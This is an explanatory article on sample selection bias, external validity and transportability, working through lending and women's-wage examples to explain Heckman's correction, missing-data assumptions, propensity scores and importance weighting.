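# Sample selection bias, external validity and transportability in statistics and causal inference

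## Samples, populations and the gap between them

Sample selection bias, external validity and transportability are terms from different research traditions for parts of the same problem, that of drawing conclusions about one population from data on another. A trial enrols patients at a research hospital, and doctors elsewhere want to know whether the treatment will help their own patients. A bank knows how its past borrowers repaid and has to judge people it has never lent to. Economists, statisticians and methodologists of social research took up the problem from the 1950s onward, and computer scientists joined them later. The groups worked separately for long periods, so their terminology is inconsistent. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) lists six other names used in machine learning alone for what it calls dataset shift,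 and reports that authors have used the same name for different things.

The source population is the population or setting the data come from, and the target population is the one to which the conclusion or prediction is meant to apply. The sample is distinct from both, though it is easily confused with the source population. *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (Degtiar and Rose, 2021) describes a cancer trial that happens to enrol no African Americans. Its source population is the larger group that the enrolled patients represent, which also contains no African Americans. If patients with severe side effects drop out before the trial ends, the source population narrows further to people who tolerate the drug. Enrolling ten times as many patients in the same way would give a more precise estimate for the source population but would not make that population any more like the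 target.

A selection indicator, S, keeps track of this. It equals 1 for a case that enters the data and 0 for a case that does not. (Authors differ on the letter, and some use S = 1 and S = 0 to label two separate populations.)

### Which part differs

Write x for the recorded traits of a case and y for its outcome. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it splits into a product:

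P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

P(x) describes how common each kind of case is. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, describes how outcomes are distributed within each kind. Source and target may differ in P(x), P(y|x), or both. If only P(x) differs, machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift.

For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants, half of them salaried and half self-employed. These applicants are the target population. If the lender granted every loan, 80% of the salaried and 40% of the self-employed would repay, so the true repayment rate is 60%. But the lender learns the outcome only for loans it grants, so S indicates approval and the source is the approved applicants.

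In case A, the lender approves 90% of salaried applicants and 30% of self-employed applicants, and within each group approval is unrelated to whether an applicant would repay. In case B, the approval rates are the same, but a loan officer sees something the application form does not record, perhaps how well a shopkeeper knows the shop's accounts. The officer approves 45% of the self-employed applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

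| | All applicants | Approved, case A | Approved, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Share of them who repay | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Self-employed | 500 | 150 | 150 |
| Share of them who repay | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Overall repayment | 60% | 70% | 75% |

Case A is selection on observables, meaning that selection does not depend on the outcome once employment is held fixed. The 70% is too high only because salaried people make up three quarters of the approved but half of the applicants. Lenders generally keep the forms of people they turn down, so they can weight each group by its share of applicants and recover the 60%. Case B is selection on unobservables, meaning that selection still depends on the outcome, or on its unrecorded causes, when employment is held fixed. Here the rate within one of the groups is wrong, so reweighting the groups cannot correct the estimate.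 Without some assumption about how the officer decides, the lender can at best work out a range for the true rate.

Bayes' rule locates the difference between the cases exactly. To get the probability of y given x among the selected cases, multiply P(y|x) by the fraction

P(S=1|x, y) / P(S=1|x)

In case A the numerator and denominator of the fraction are equal, so P(y|x) is the same among the approved as among all applicants. Statisticians call such a selection process ignorable, because an analyst with the recorded data can leave it out of the analysis of y given x. In case B the fraction for self-employed people who would repay is 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, so a repayment rate of 40% among all self-employed applicants becomes 60% among those approved. The lender knows the denominator, since it can count how many self-employed applicants it approved. It does not know the numerator, which depends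 on whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The lender therefore cannot determine which case it is in from the loan book alone.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside shifts in which both factors change because they considered them rarer than the others and, at the time of writing, impossible to solve. Calling them impossible seems fair if it means impossible without extra assumptions. The claim that they are rarer is harder to accept for lending, where one officer with a useful hunch is enough to produce such a shift.

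Real lenders have such officers. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who reject an applicant with a court judgment for debt, although the scoring model, which had no access to the judgment, recommended approval. A lender can also end up in case B without any officer, if a new privacy rule forbids it to use a variable that its old model used. A fully automated lender that keeps records of every past rule is closer to case A.

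### A model trained on approved loans

A lender faces this problem when it trains a model on approved loans and then uses it on everyone who applies. In case A the damage may be slight, because a model that takes employment into account will learn repayment rates of 80% and 40%, which are correct for all applicants. In case B it will learn that self-employed people repay 60% of the time. If the lender trusted that figure and approved the 350 self-employed applicants it used to refuse, only 110 of them, or 31%, would repay.

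Developers usually test a model on data they held back, but this does not catch the error because the held-back loans are also approved loans. In a simulation by Kozodoi and colleagues, the estimated share of bad loans among the applicants the model would accept was about 1.4% in a test of this kind and about 21% on a sample that represented all applicants. The simulation used selection on recorded variables only, so even this benign kind of selection can make a test badly misleading.

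To test this properly, the lender has to grant some loans at random, including loans it expects not to be repaid. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes how expensive this is. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, granted some loans this way. Kozodoi and colleagues report that 39% of its 39,579 ordinarily accepted loans went bad, meaning at least three consecutive months of arrears, compared with 66% of 1,967 loans approved at random. The repayment rates were therefore 61% and 34%, a wider gap than in either case of the example.

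Lenders without such data sometimes use weaker checks. *AI-BAAM* (2025), on credit scoring for small Malaysian firms, applied a model built on approved applicants to 264 rejected ones and rated them all as medium or high risk. The paper presents this as validation that the model also works for rejected applicants, but the evidence is weak because they have no repayment record. The exercise can only show that the model's ratings are consistent with the original rejections, and those same lending decisions determined which applicants were in the data used to build the model.

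### Three sources of mismatch

The first source of mismatch is who enters the sample, and approval is one example. Volunteering for a trial, answering a survey and dropping out of a study work the same way. The data then include only some of the target's cases, and the question is which ones are missing. Degtiar and Rose use "generalizability" only for this situation, in which the source is a subset of the target.

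The gap can also arise from where the study was done. *Variable selection for transportability* (2019) considers applying the results of a study of Finnish patients to a population in the United States. No American was a candidate for that study, so S now marks which of the two populations a person belongs to. Degtiar and Rose call this problem transportability, a term that has since acquired a stricter meaning: whether a causal effect in the target can be computed from source experiments, data on the target and stated causal assumptions. Degtiar and Rose also list differences between places in setting, in the treatment itself (its dosage, or the training of the staff who give it) and in how and when researchers measure the outcome. Most statistical methods address differences between people and assume these other differences don't matter.

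The remaining source of the gap is change after the sample is drawn. A lender may have a perfect random sample of last year's applicants and still make poor predictions in a recession. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives rising wages as an example of covariate shift, since they gradually make a model that rates people by income out of date. Its example of a change in P(y|x) is a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy. If prices rise along with wages, however, a given income comes to mean a less secure borrower, so P(y|x) changes in the wage example too. Some changes are deliberate, as when people who send spam study the filter and rewrite their messages to get past it.

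The source of the gap matters mathematically. Selection can only remove cases from the target, so every kind of case in the data must also exist in the target. This need not hold when the data and the target come from different countries or years. Moreno-Torres and colleagues conclude that selection on recorded variables can always be treated as covariate shift, but that some covariate shifts cannot arise from selection.

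Overlap is the opposite requirement, that every kind of case in the target has some chance of appearing in the data. In symbols, P(S=1|x) is above zero for every x that occurs in the target. A lender that never approves self-employed applicants violates this requirement. It then can't recover the 60% even in case A, because its loan book has no data on half the applicants.

### When the question is causal

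So far the lender has wanted a prediction. It may also want to know the effect of an action, such as whether texting borrowers a reminder before each due date raises repayment. Each borrower then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) with the reminder and Y(0) without it, and the causal effect for that borrower is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same borrower, so researchers try to estimate average effects over groups.

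Randomization can mean two things here. In random assignment a coin decides which people in the study get the reminder, so that the two groups differ only by chance. In random sampling a lottery decides who is in the study at all. Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, separate the two jobs with a short piece of algebra. Let D be the difference in average outcome between the treated and untreated people in a study. Its error as an estimate of the average effect in the population is

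(population effect − D) = (population effect − sample effect) + (sample effect − D)

The first bracket on the right is error from selection, and the second is error from imbalance between the treated and untreated groups. Random assignment addresses only the second. If recorded and unrecorded traits do not interact, each bracket splits further into a part due to recorded traits and a part due to unrecorded ones.

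Suppose the reminder would add 2 percentage points to repayment among salaried applicants and 10 among the self-employed, and the average effect across all applicants is 6 points. The lender runs a flawless coin-toss experiment on the approved borrowers of case A, three quarters of whom are salaried. Apart from chance error, the estimated effect will be 4 points. This is correct for those borrowers, so the experiment has internal validity, meaning that its causal conclusion holds for the cases and conditions studied. It lacks external validity for all applicants, because the estimate is 2 points below their average effect. There would be no error if the reminder worked equally well on everyone, if the lender approved everyone, or if the lender wanted to know the effect only on approved borrowers.

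Imai and colleagues illustrate this with two studies of breast cancer surgery. In one, the US National Institutes of Health randomly assigned 237 women to mastectomy or to an operation that conserves the breast. All of them had agreed to take part and could travel for follow-up visits, and the published reports do not explain exactly how the researchers selected them. The other study used records of about 5,000 patients from general practice, whose doctors had chosen the treatment. It was less prone to selection problems but more prone to imbalance between the treatment groups. The broader study found that the trial results held up, though the trial's design had not guaranteed this.

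Computer scientists write the same causal question as P(y|do(x)), the distribution of y if somebody sets x to a given value for everyone. P(y|x), by contrast, is the distribution of y among cases that happen to have that value. By custom, the x in do(x) is the thing somebody sets, here the reminder, not the recorded traits. If the lender's staff send reminders mainly to borrowers they worry about, borrowers who get reminders may well repay less often than those who don't, even though each reminder helps.

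A causal graph draws this with arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the staff's worry to the reminder, another from the borrower's circumstances to both the worry and repayment, and a third from the reminder to repayment. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) defines do(x) as an operation on such a model that deletes whatever normally determines x, sets x to a constant and leaves every other mechanism alone. In the graph, this removes the arrow into the reminder, as assigning reminders by coin toss does in practice.

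These graphs can also show selection. In case B, employment and the officer's impression both cause approval, so approval is a collider, a variable with two causes. Looking only at approved cases creates an association between the two causes. Even if self-employed and salaried applicants made equally good impressions, the self-employed applicants who were approved would make a better impression on average than the approved salaried ones.

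A quantity is identified if the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the given kind fix its value. In Pearl and Bareinboim's formulation, any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same data must also give the same value for that quantity. The repayment rate in case B fails this test. In a second possible world, 60% of all self-employed applicants would repay and the officer has no special insight. The lender would receive the same forms, approve the same numbers and see the same repayments as in case B, but the true rate would be 70% instead of 60%. Assuming that employment explains approval rules out the world of case B and so identifies the rate as 70%, whether or not the assumption is true. When the assumptions and data leave a range of possible values, econometricians call this partial identification.

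Researchers have taken six main approaches to the gap between samples and populations. In 1957 the psychologist Donald Campbell distinguished internal from external validity and treated generalization as a matter of research design. In the 1970s the economist James Heckman modelled the selection process itself. During the 1970s and 1980s, Donald Rubin and other statisticians worked out what follows if recorded variables explain selection. From 1989 on, the economist Charles Manski proposed putting bounds on quantities that the data cannot determine. Between 2011 and 2014, Pearl and Bareinboim used causal graphs to derive the conditions under which a result carries over to another population. Since 2016, statisticians and machine-learning researchers have looked for relations that stay stable across environments.

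## Modelling how the sample was selected

In much of the data that economists use, people decide for themselves whether they enter the sample, unlike in the lending example, where a loan officer decided. A woman's wage appears in a survey only if she took a job, and a migrant's earnings abroad exist only because the migrant left. Economists already had a theory of such choices, in which people take the option that is worth most to them. They therefore proposed writing the choice as its own equation and estimating it together with the outcome equation.

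The idea goes back to A. D. Roy, who in 1951 imagined a community whose members could hunt rabbits or catch trout. Each person has some skill at both and takes up whichever pays better, so the earnings of those who fish are a poor guide to what the hunters would earn by fishing. Whether those who fish are better at it than average depends on how much people differ in each skill and how strongly the two skills are correlated.

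In James Tobin's 1958 model of household spending, a household's inclination to buy can take any value, but its spending cannot fall below zero, so all the reluctant households look alike in the data. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error*, thought that most economists had concentrated on the floor at zero, when the important feature was that a rule determined which values the economist got to see. In Tobin's model one equation governs both the rule and the value. Later authors pointed out that the two could have separate equations, and in 1974 Reuben Gronau and H. Gregg Lewis applied this to the wages of working women. In their model, a woman works if her market wage, which an employer would pay her, is higher than her reservation wage, the lowest for which she would take a job. Heckman's 1974 model added hours of work, which rise with the gap between the two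 wages. His 1976 article and the 1977 paper, whose journal version came out in 1979, made models of this kind easy to estimate.

Heckman acknowledged that most competent analysts knew about selection bias, but wrote that "the accepted econometric practice has been to ignore the problem" when calculating estimates and then to qualify the results in words. Such caveats don't give the size or direction of the bias. He added that analysts create selection themselves, for instance when they study married women's work over several years and keep only families that stayed together.

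Modelling selection can also change a study's conclusion. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, give the example of the SAT, an American college entrance test. Studies of students within particular colleges had found that SAT scores hardly predicted who would graduate. But students choose where to apply, colleges choose whom to admit, and admitted students choose whether to attend. In 1983, Charles Manski and David Wise analysed these stages jointly with graduation and found that SAT scores strongly predicted it.

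### The extra term

Let y be a woman's log wage and x the recorded traits that affect it, such as schooling. Let z be the recorded traits that affect whether she works, which will usually include most of x. The model has two equations:

y = xβ + u

S = 1 if zγ + v > 0, and S = 0 otherwise

The coefficients β and γ are unknown, and u and v stand for the unrecorded causes of wages and of working. Both average zero among all women, whatever their recorded traits, so a regression on everyone's wages would recover β. Among working women, however, the average wage is

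E(y | x, z, S=1) = xβ + E(u | v > −zγ)

If u and v are independent, the last term is zero. This is selection on observables, and leaving out the women who do not work only makes the estimates less precise. If u and v are correlated, the last term changes with z, and an ordinary regression of wages on x omits it. Heckman could therefore treat missing outcomes as a missing explanatory variable, a "specification error" that econometricians already knew how to analyse.

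To calculate the missing term, he assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution. The scale of v is arbitrary, so its variance can be set to 1. Write σ for the covariance of u and v. Under joint normality, women with a given v have an average u of σv. It remains to find the average v among women who work, and for a normal variable this is

E(v | v > −zγ) = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ) = λ(zγ)

Here φ is the height of the standard normal curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of it, so Φ(zγ) is the probability that a woman with traits z works. The ratio λ is the inverse Mills ratio. It is near zero for women who are almost certain to work and grows as the probability of working falls. Putting the pieces together gives

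E(y | x, z, S=1) = xβ + σλ(zγ)

In the two-step estimator, the analyst first fits a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes with normal errors, to workers and nonworkers together. This gives an estimate of γ, which the analyst uses to calculate λ for each working woman. The analyst then regresses the workers' wages on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates σ, and testing whether it is zero is a test for selection bias. Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan later introduced this procedure to machine learning.

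Fitting the probit requires recorded traits for people whose outcomes are missing. A lender that keeps rejected applicants' forms has these records, and Heckman calls such a sample censored. A survey of employees alone is a truncated sample. It has no data on nonworkers, so the analyst cannot fit the probit and can use the method only if the selection probabilities are known from another source.

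### Children and wages

Suppose young children have no effect on the wages employers offer but lower the share of women who work from about 84% to 50%. Suppose also that the covariance σ is 0.5, so the unrecorded traits that lead women to work tend to go with higher pay.

| | No young children | Young children |
|---|---|---|
| Share who work | 84% | 50% |
| Inverse Mills ratio λ | 0.288 | 0.798 |
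| Log wage of workers, relative to all women in the group | +0.144 | +0.399 |

Mothers of young children who work tend to have strong unrecorded reasons for doing so. They therefore differ more from all mothers than working women without children differ from all women without children. The average wage of working mothers will be higher than that of working women without children by 0.5 × (0.798 − 0.288), or about 0.26 log points (roughly 29%). In a regression on working women, the whole difference would appear as an effect of having children.

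If σ were −0.5, working mothers would appear to earn 0.26 log points less. Because of this possibility, Heckman warned that lower wages among working mothers are not necessarily evidence of discrimination or missed work experience.

### A variable that affects selection only

An analyst who had only the wages and employment rates of these two groups could not discover that children have no effect. The observed wage difference satisfies

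0.26 = effect of children + σ × 0.51

and this one equation has two unknowns. An effect of zero with σ = 0.5 fits it, but so does an effect of 0.26 with σ = 0.

When traits take many values, as years of schooling does, the data can in principle separate the effects of x and λ even if x and z contain the same variables, because the wage equation is a straight line in x and λ is a curve. The estimate then depends entirely on the exact shape of the curve, which, as Winship and Mare note, analysts can seldom justify on substantive grounds. λ is also nearly straight over much of its range, which makes it almost collinear with x, meaning that the two move together so closely that the regression cannot separate their effects. In a 2000 review of simulation studies, Patrick Puhani advised checking for this collinearity first and, where it was severe, preferring an ordinary regression on the selected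 sample.

The usual remedy is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that some variable in z affects selection but has no direct effect on the outcome. Suppose a husband's income affects whether his wife works but not the wage she could earn. Suppose also that only 50% of childless women with high-earning husbands work. These women have the same λ as the mothers in the table, so comparing the two groups' wages cancels the selection term and leaves the effect of children. If the wages are equal, children have no effect and σ must be 0.5.

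An advantage of modelling selection as a choice is that economic theory suggests many variables like this, though the theory doesn't guarantee that they are valid. For instance, people tend to marry partners of similar ability, so a husband's income may be correlated with his wife's unrecorded earning power. It would be impossible to detect such a failure from the two-group data in the example.

### Heckman's estimates for married women

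Heckman tried the method on the 1967 National Longitudinal Survey of women aged 30 to 44. His sample was 1,735 white married women whose husbands had worked in 1966, and 812 of the women had worked that year too. Young children and a well-paid husband made a woman less likely to work, and schooling made her more likely to.

In the wage equation, the coefficient on λ was only marginally significant, and the correction hardly changed the other coefficients. Heckman judged the uncorrected equation the best of those he tried.

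In the uncorrected regression for hours of work, each additional child under six was associated with 141 fewer hours a year. With λ included, the figure was 925. Heckman attributed the difference to two effects that a young child has on the average hours of working women. Mothers who keep their jobs work fewer hours, but the mothers least inclined to work leave the sample, which raises the average and masks most of the reduction. Combining the two effects gave 207 fewer hours, fairly close to the uncorrected estimate. The 925 figure is the reduction for a given woman who goes on working, while the 207 figure describes how the average hours of working women vary with the number of young children they have.

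The figure of 925 is fragile, though. Heckman obtained it after replacing each woman's recorded work experience with a prediction from her other traits, because the unrecorded tastes that lead a woman to work now have probably led her to work in the past. A statistical test supported the replacement. With recorded experience, the coefficient on λ was −202 and insignificant, compared with 2,401 in his preferred version. Swings of this size are not surprising, because the equations for hours and for working contained the same variables, so there was no exclusion restriction and the correction relied only on the curvature of λ.

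### The gender wage gap

The best-known later application is to the pay gap between women and men in the United States. Mulligan and Rubinstein (2005), in *Selection, Investment, and Women's Relative Wages Since 1975*, reported that the gap in log earnings among people aged 25 to 54 who worked full-time all year narrowed from 0.53 in 1975 to 0.34 in 1995. This could mean that employers were offering women better wages relative to men, or that different women were working. Mulligan and Rubinstein (2008), in *Selection, investment, and women's relative wages over time*, applied Heckman's estimator to successive years of the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey. They concluded that most of the apparent narrowing came from changes in which women worked. In the 1970s the women who worked full-time had less unrecorded earning power than those who did not, and by the 1990s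 they had more.

Roy's model explains how the sign could reverse. A woman works if her market wage exceeds her reservation wage, and unrecorded traits affect both. Williams (2015), in *Female labor force participation*, a set of lecture notes, derives the condition under which working women have above-average earning power:

(spread of market wages) / (spread of reservation wages) > ρ

The spreads are the standard deviations due to unrecorded traits, and ρ is the correlation between those traits' effects on the two wages. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the spreads are 0.3 for market wages and 0.5 for reservation wages. The ratio of the market spread to the reservation spread is then 0.6, which is below ρ. Women with high earning power tend to stay at home in this case, because the traits that raise their market wage raise the value of their time at home by even more. If the spread of market wages grows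 to 0.5, the ratio becomes 1 and selection turns positive. Wage inequality did grow over these decades. Mulligan and Rubinstein, in *The Closing of the Gender Gap as a Roy Model Illusion*, argue that growing inequality among women changed selection in this way and created the illusion that the wage gap between women and men was closing.

Some of the evidence for the reversal doesn't depend on Heckman's correction. Mulligan and Rubinstein compared the family backgrounds and cognitive test scores of women who worked and women who did not. In the 1970s the nonworkers had the better backgrounds, and in the 1980s and 1990s the workers did. This supports the direction of the change, but estimating the size of the wage bias from it requires further assumptions.

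The amount is in doubt because of Mulligan and Rubinstein's excluded variable, which was the number of children aged six or under, combined with marital status. Williams calls this exclusion "not very plausible". The Current Population Survey does not record how many years a woman has actually worked, so if mothers have spent more time out of work, the number of young children will be related to wages through this unrecorded experience.

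Mulligan and Rubinstein also tried identification at infinity, which needs neither normal errors nor an excluded variable. It uses only groups in which nearly everyone works, so little selection can remain. The results were similar, but the agreement is less reassuring because the women in these groups were unrepresentative. Blau, Kahn and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Selection into the Labor Force on the Gender Wage Gap*, point out that 98% of them had an advanced degree and 76% had never married. The gap has closed more slowly among high earners than at the median, so this sample could show little progress even if most women had made some.

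Bar, Kim and Leukhina reran the analysis with the husband's income added to the equation predicting who works. This halved the share of the narrowing explained by changing selection, from 78% to 39%, and raised the share explained by declining discrimination from 7% to 42%. They also found positive selection as early as the 1970s, so in their analysis the sign of selection never reversed.

Blau and colleagues tried to rely less on the model. They used the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same people for years. When someone had no wage in a given year, they looked for one in adjacent survey years, and they also counted part-time workers. This left at most 10% of men and 20% of women of prime working age without a wage. For these people, they used recorded traits to estimate the chances of a wage in each tenth of the distribution. In the published version, Blau and colleagues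 (2024) report that the median gap in wage offers fell by 0.378 log points between 1981 and 2015, a larger fall than appears without any correction. A gap of 0.242 log points remained, meaning that the median woman's wage offer was about 79% of the median man's.

The two studies cover different periods, so they do not contradict each other outright, and filling in the last missing wages from recorded traits itself assumes selection on observables. Still, Blau and colleagues found that as they added more observed wages, all the major correction methods converged on the same answer. Their estimates seem the most trustworthy of those here, mainly because they had fewer wages to guess.

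### The objection to normality

Even with a valid excluded variable, Heckman's estimator requires v to be normal and the mean of u to rise linearly with v. In the example of the mothers, changing the shape of v's distribution changes the selection effect, even if the employment rates, the variance and the σ of 0.5 stay the same. If v is uniformly distributed, selection raises working mothers' relative wages by about 0.3 log points. If v has a long exponential tail of women strongly averse to working, selection raises them by 0.17. In that case, an analyst who knew σ but wrongly assumed that v was normal would subtract 0.26 from the observed difference of 0.17 and conclude that children lower wages by about 8%.

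In 1983 Arthur Goldberger studied the simplest case, estimating an average when values beyond some limit are missing. As Winship and Mare summarize his result, assuming normality led to substantial bias even when the true distribution was the logistic, which closely resembles the normal. The correction could do worse than the plain average of the observed cases. Other work they cite found that the bias was minimal when 75% of the sample was complete and substantial in almost all cases when less than half was. These results concern Tobin's one-equation model. In 1992 Winship and Mare knew of no empirical study that had directly tested how sensitive Heckman's method was in the standard two-equation model. Robert LaLonde's 1986 comparison of closely related estimators with a randomized experiment had given mixed results.

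Statisticians and econometricians debated this in *Drawing Inferences from Self-Selected Samples*, a 1986 volume edited by Howard Wainer. Robert Glynn, Nan Laird and Donald Rubin compared selection models with mixture models, which describe the observed and missing cases separately, by P(y|S=1) and P(y|S=0). The data contain no outcomes from the missing cases, so the analyst has to state explicitly how they differ from the observed ones or collect outcomes from some of them. In a selection model, the assumed shape of the errors determines how the two groups differ, and that assumption is much easier to overlook.

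Heckman and Richard Robb, who also wrote for the volume, could answer that normality was never essential to the approach. Some of their methods use repeated observations of the same people. If the unrecorded causes of selection stay constant over time, subtracting each person's average removes them, whatever their distribution. A simpler reply is that an analyst who makes no correction is also making an assumption. An ordinary regression on the selected sample amounts to setting σ to zero, which may be the least believable value if people choose with their own prospects in mind. This seems a sound defence of modelling selection, but it doesn't show that a given correction brings the estimate closer to the truth. In small samples, the correction may not do so even when the errors are normal.

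### Weaker assumptions

From the 1980s, econometricians developed semiparametric versions, which keep part of the model's structure and estimate the form of the rest from the data. Several of them change the second step. Whitney Newey replaced the inverse Mills ratio, λ, with a flexible series of terms, and Stephen Cosslett replaced it with a step function. James Powell removed the selection term by comparing pairs of people with nearly equal values of the selection index zγ, much as in the earlier comparison of mothers with childless women.

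Hyungtaik Ahn and Powell relaxed the first step as well. They estimated each person's probability of selection by averaging over people with similar traits, instead of using a probit, and then compared pairs of people with similar probabilities. In 2003 Mitali Das, Newey and Francis Vella also stopped requiring the outcome equation to be linear.

These methods need an excluded variable even more than Heckman's does, because they do not fix the shape of λ and so cannot use its curvature for identification. Most also still assume that selection affects the outcome only through a single number, such as the probability of being selected, and that its effect adds to that of x. Powell's method cannot recover the intercept of the wage equation, because subtracting one person's wage from another's removes it. This is a serious problem for a study of the gender gap, which is a difference in the overall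 level of wages. Identification at infinity can recover the intercept, but it relies on a small and unusual group.

Winship and Mare compare several of these estimators on one model of married women's hours of work. The versions that kept the probit and relaxed only the second step gave results much like Heckman's, with slightly larger standard errors. When Ahn and Powell relaxed both steps, some coefficients changed markedly, and the standard errors became very large. Manski responded to such findings by reporting the range of results consistent with the data, which in this case was very wide.

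## Assuming that recorded variables explain selection

Heckman's method is meant to estimate the influence of unrecorded variables. Statisticians who worked on surveys and incomplete records mostly tried to record more of the relevant variables instead. If an analyst records everything that affects both selection and the outcome, selection is on observables, and the analyst needs neither an excluded variable nor an assumption about the distribution of the errors.

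In case B of the lending example, the officer relied on an impression that the application form does not record. Suppose the officer had written it down as good or poor, and had approved 60% of the self-employed applicants who made a good impression and 10% of those who made a poor one.

| Self-employed applicants | Good impression | Poor impression |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 300 |
| Share who would repay | 70% | 20% |
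| Approved | 120 | 30 |
| Approved and repaid | 84 | 6 |

The totals are the same as in case B, with 150 approvals and 90 repayments, but within each column, approved applicants repay at the same rate as all applicants. Recording one more variable has changed selection on unobservables into selection on observables. The lender can now apply the rates of 70% and 20% to the 200 and 300 people who applied, which gives the correct total of 200 repayers, or 40% of applicants.

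### When an analyst can ignore the selection process

Rubin (1973), in *Missing at Random*, observed that most articles on missing values ignored whatever had caused them, and asked when this was justified. The full answer came in Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*. Let θ stand for the parameters of the data, such as repayment rates, and ψ for those of the selection process, such as approval rates. The data consist of observed values, y_obs, and missing values, y_mis. Here S is the whole pattern of what is observed and what is missing. The probability of everything the analyst sees is

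P(y_obs, S | θ, ψ) = Σ P(y_obs, y_mis | θ) · P(S | y_obs, y_mis, ψ)

where the sum runs over all the values the missing data could have had. The data are missing at random if the last factor is the same for all of those values. It can then move outside the sum:

P(y_obs, S | θ, ψ) = P(y_obs | θ) · P(S | y_obs, ψ)

Likelihood inference compares values of θ by how probable they make the data. The factor for selection does not contain θ, so the analyst can drop it without changing the comparison.

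This last step also requires θ and ψ to be distinct, meaning that knowing one would not help the analyst infer the other. Suppose head office had set the approval rate for self-employed applicants at three quarters of their true repayment rate. An analyst who knew this rule could infer from the 30% approval rate that 40% would repay, without looking at any loans. Dropping the selection factor would discard that information. The estimate would usually still be right in a large sample, so a lack of distinctness is much less serious than the failure of missing at random in case B.

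Standard errors and significance tests depend on how an estimate would vary over repeated samples. For these, Rubin required that the pattern of missing data depend on neither the missing nor the observed values. *Missing Data Assumptions* (2021) argues for a weaker condition when the analyst measures precision by the curvature of the likelihood for the data actually observed.

Later authors sorted missing data into three kinds. Data are missing completely at random if missingness is unrelated to any values, observed or not, as when a lender approves loans by lottery. Case A is missing at random, and case B is missing not at random. The term "missing at random" is misleading, since in case A outcomes are missing for 70% of self-employed people and only 10% of salaried people.

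All of this assumes that the missing values exist in some sense. The US National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) discusses an AIDS trial that measures patients' immune cells over several years. If a patient moves away, it makes sense to ask what the later counts would have been, but it is less clear that a patient who died has missing counts. Lenders face a milder version of this problem, because whether a rejected applicant would have repaid depends on the size and terms of a loan that nobody offered.

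Ignoring the selection process is attractive mainly because modelling it is difficult. *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets* (2017) notes that the parameters of such models are often poorly identified, and Heckman's estimates for hours of work support this.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

Survey statisticians had used a similar idea since at least 1952, when Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published a general estimator for samples in which some units are more likely to appear than others. A farm with a 1 in 50 chance of selection counts 50 times, and a farm with a 1 in 5 chance counts five times. The weighted total, averaged over all the samples the survey could have drawn, equals the true total, whatever the farms produce. Horvitz and Thompson needed no assumption about why farms entered the sample, because the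 survey's designers had set the chances. Most other analysts have to estimate the chances from recorded variables and assume that nothing else related to the outcome affected selection.

In 1983 Paul Rosenbaum and Rubin applied this reasoning to causal effects. One of each borrower's two potential outcomes is always missing, so whoever sends the reminders is running a selection process. Write T = 1 for borrowers who get one. Treatment is strongly ignorable if

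(Y(1), Y(0)) is independent of T given x, and 0 < P(T=1|x) < 1

The inequality requires overlap, meaning that borrowers with any given x have some chance of getting a reminder and some chance of not getting one. Rosenbaum and Rubin called P(T=1|x) the propensity score and proved that if treatment is strongly ignorable given all of x, it is also strongly ignorable given this single number. Suppose staff send reminders to a third of young salaried borrowers and a third of older self-employed ones. An analyst can pool the two groups, because they will appear in the same proportions among borrowers with and without reminders. The analyst can match borrowers on the score, group them by it or weight them by its inverse. Researchers later used similar weights to extend trial results to new populations.

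Heckman's correction also condenses the recorded variables into a selection probability. It uses that probability to estimate the effect of unrecorded causes, an effect that Rosenbaum and Rubin assume is zero.

The same weights work for any quantity g(x, y), including the error of a prediction. Its average in the target is

Σ g(x, y) · P(y|x) · P(x)

If P(y|x) is the same in the source, the analyst can replace it with P(y|x, S=1). Multiplying and dividing by P(x|S=1) then gives

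Σ [P(x) / P(x|S=1)] · g(x, y) · P(y|x, S=1) · P(x|S=1)

This is the source average of g multiplied by the weight w(x) = P(x)/P(x|S=1). By Bayes' rule, the weight equals P(S=1)/P(S=1|x), which is the inverse probability of selection times a constant. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives both forms, for covariate shift and for sample selection. Replacing P(y|x) with P(y|x, S=1) is valid exactly when S is independent of Y given X, so covariate shift, selection on observables and ignorable selection are the same assumption in this setting. Dividing by P(x|S=1) also requires overlap.

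### When weights help a model

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed that in large samples, whether an analyst should weight the data before fitting a model depends on whether the model is correct. If it is, one value of its parameters gives the right distribution of outcomes for every kind of case, no matter which kinds are common in the data. Weights then only add noise, so ordinary maximum likelihood is better. If the model is wrong, the parameters that fit best overall depend on which cases are common, and weighting by the ratio of target to source finds the best fit to the target.

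For example, a lender might model the cost of servicing a loan as proportional to its size. It has data on 90 loans of €2,000 and 10 loans of €1,000, and is entering a market where these proportions are reversed. To match that market, each small loan gets a weight of 9 and each large one a weight of 1/9. If costs are proportional to size and have the same variance at both sizes, the weighted estimate has about 18 times the variance of the unweighted one.

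Now suppose that the true average cost is €50 for a small loan and €70 for a large one, so the model is wrong. Apart from chance error, the unweighted fit predicts €35 and €71, and the weighted fit predicts €45 and €91. Weighting makes the predictions for large loans worse but reduces the mean squared error in the new market by two thirds.

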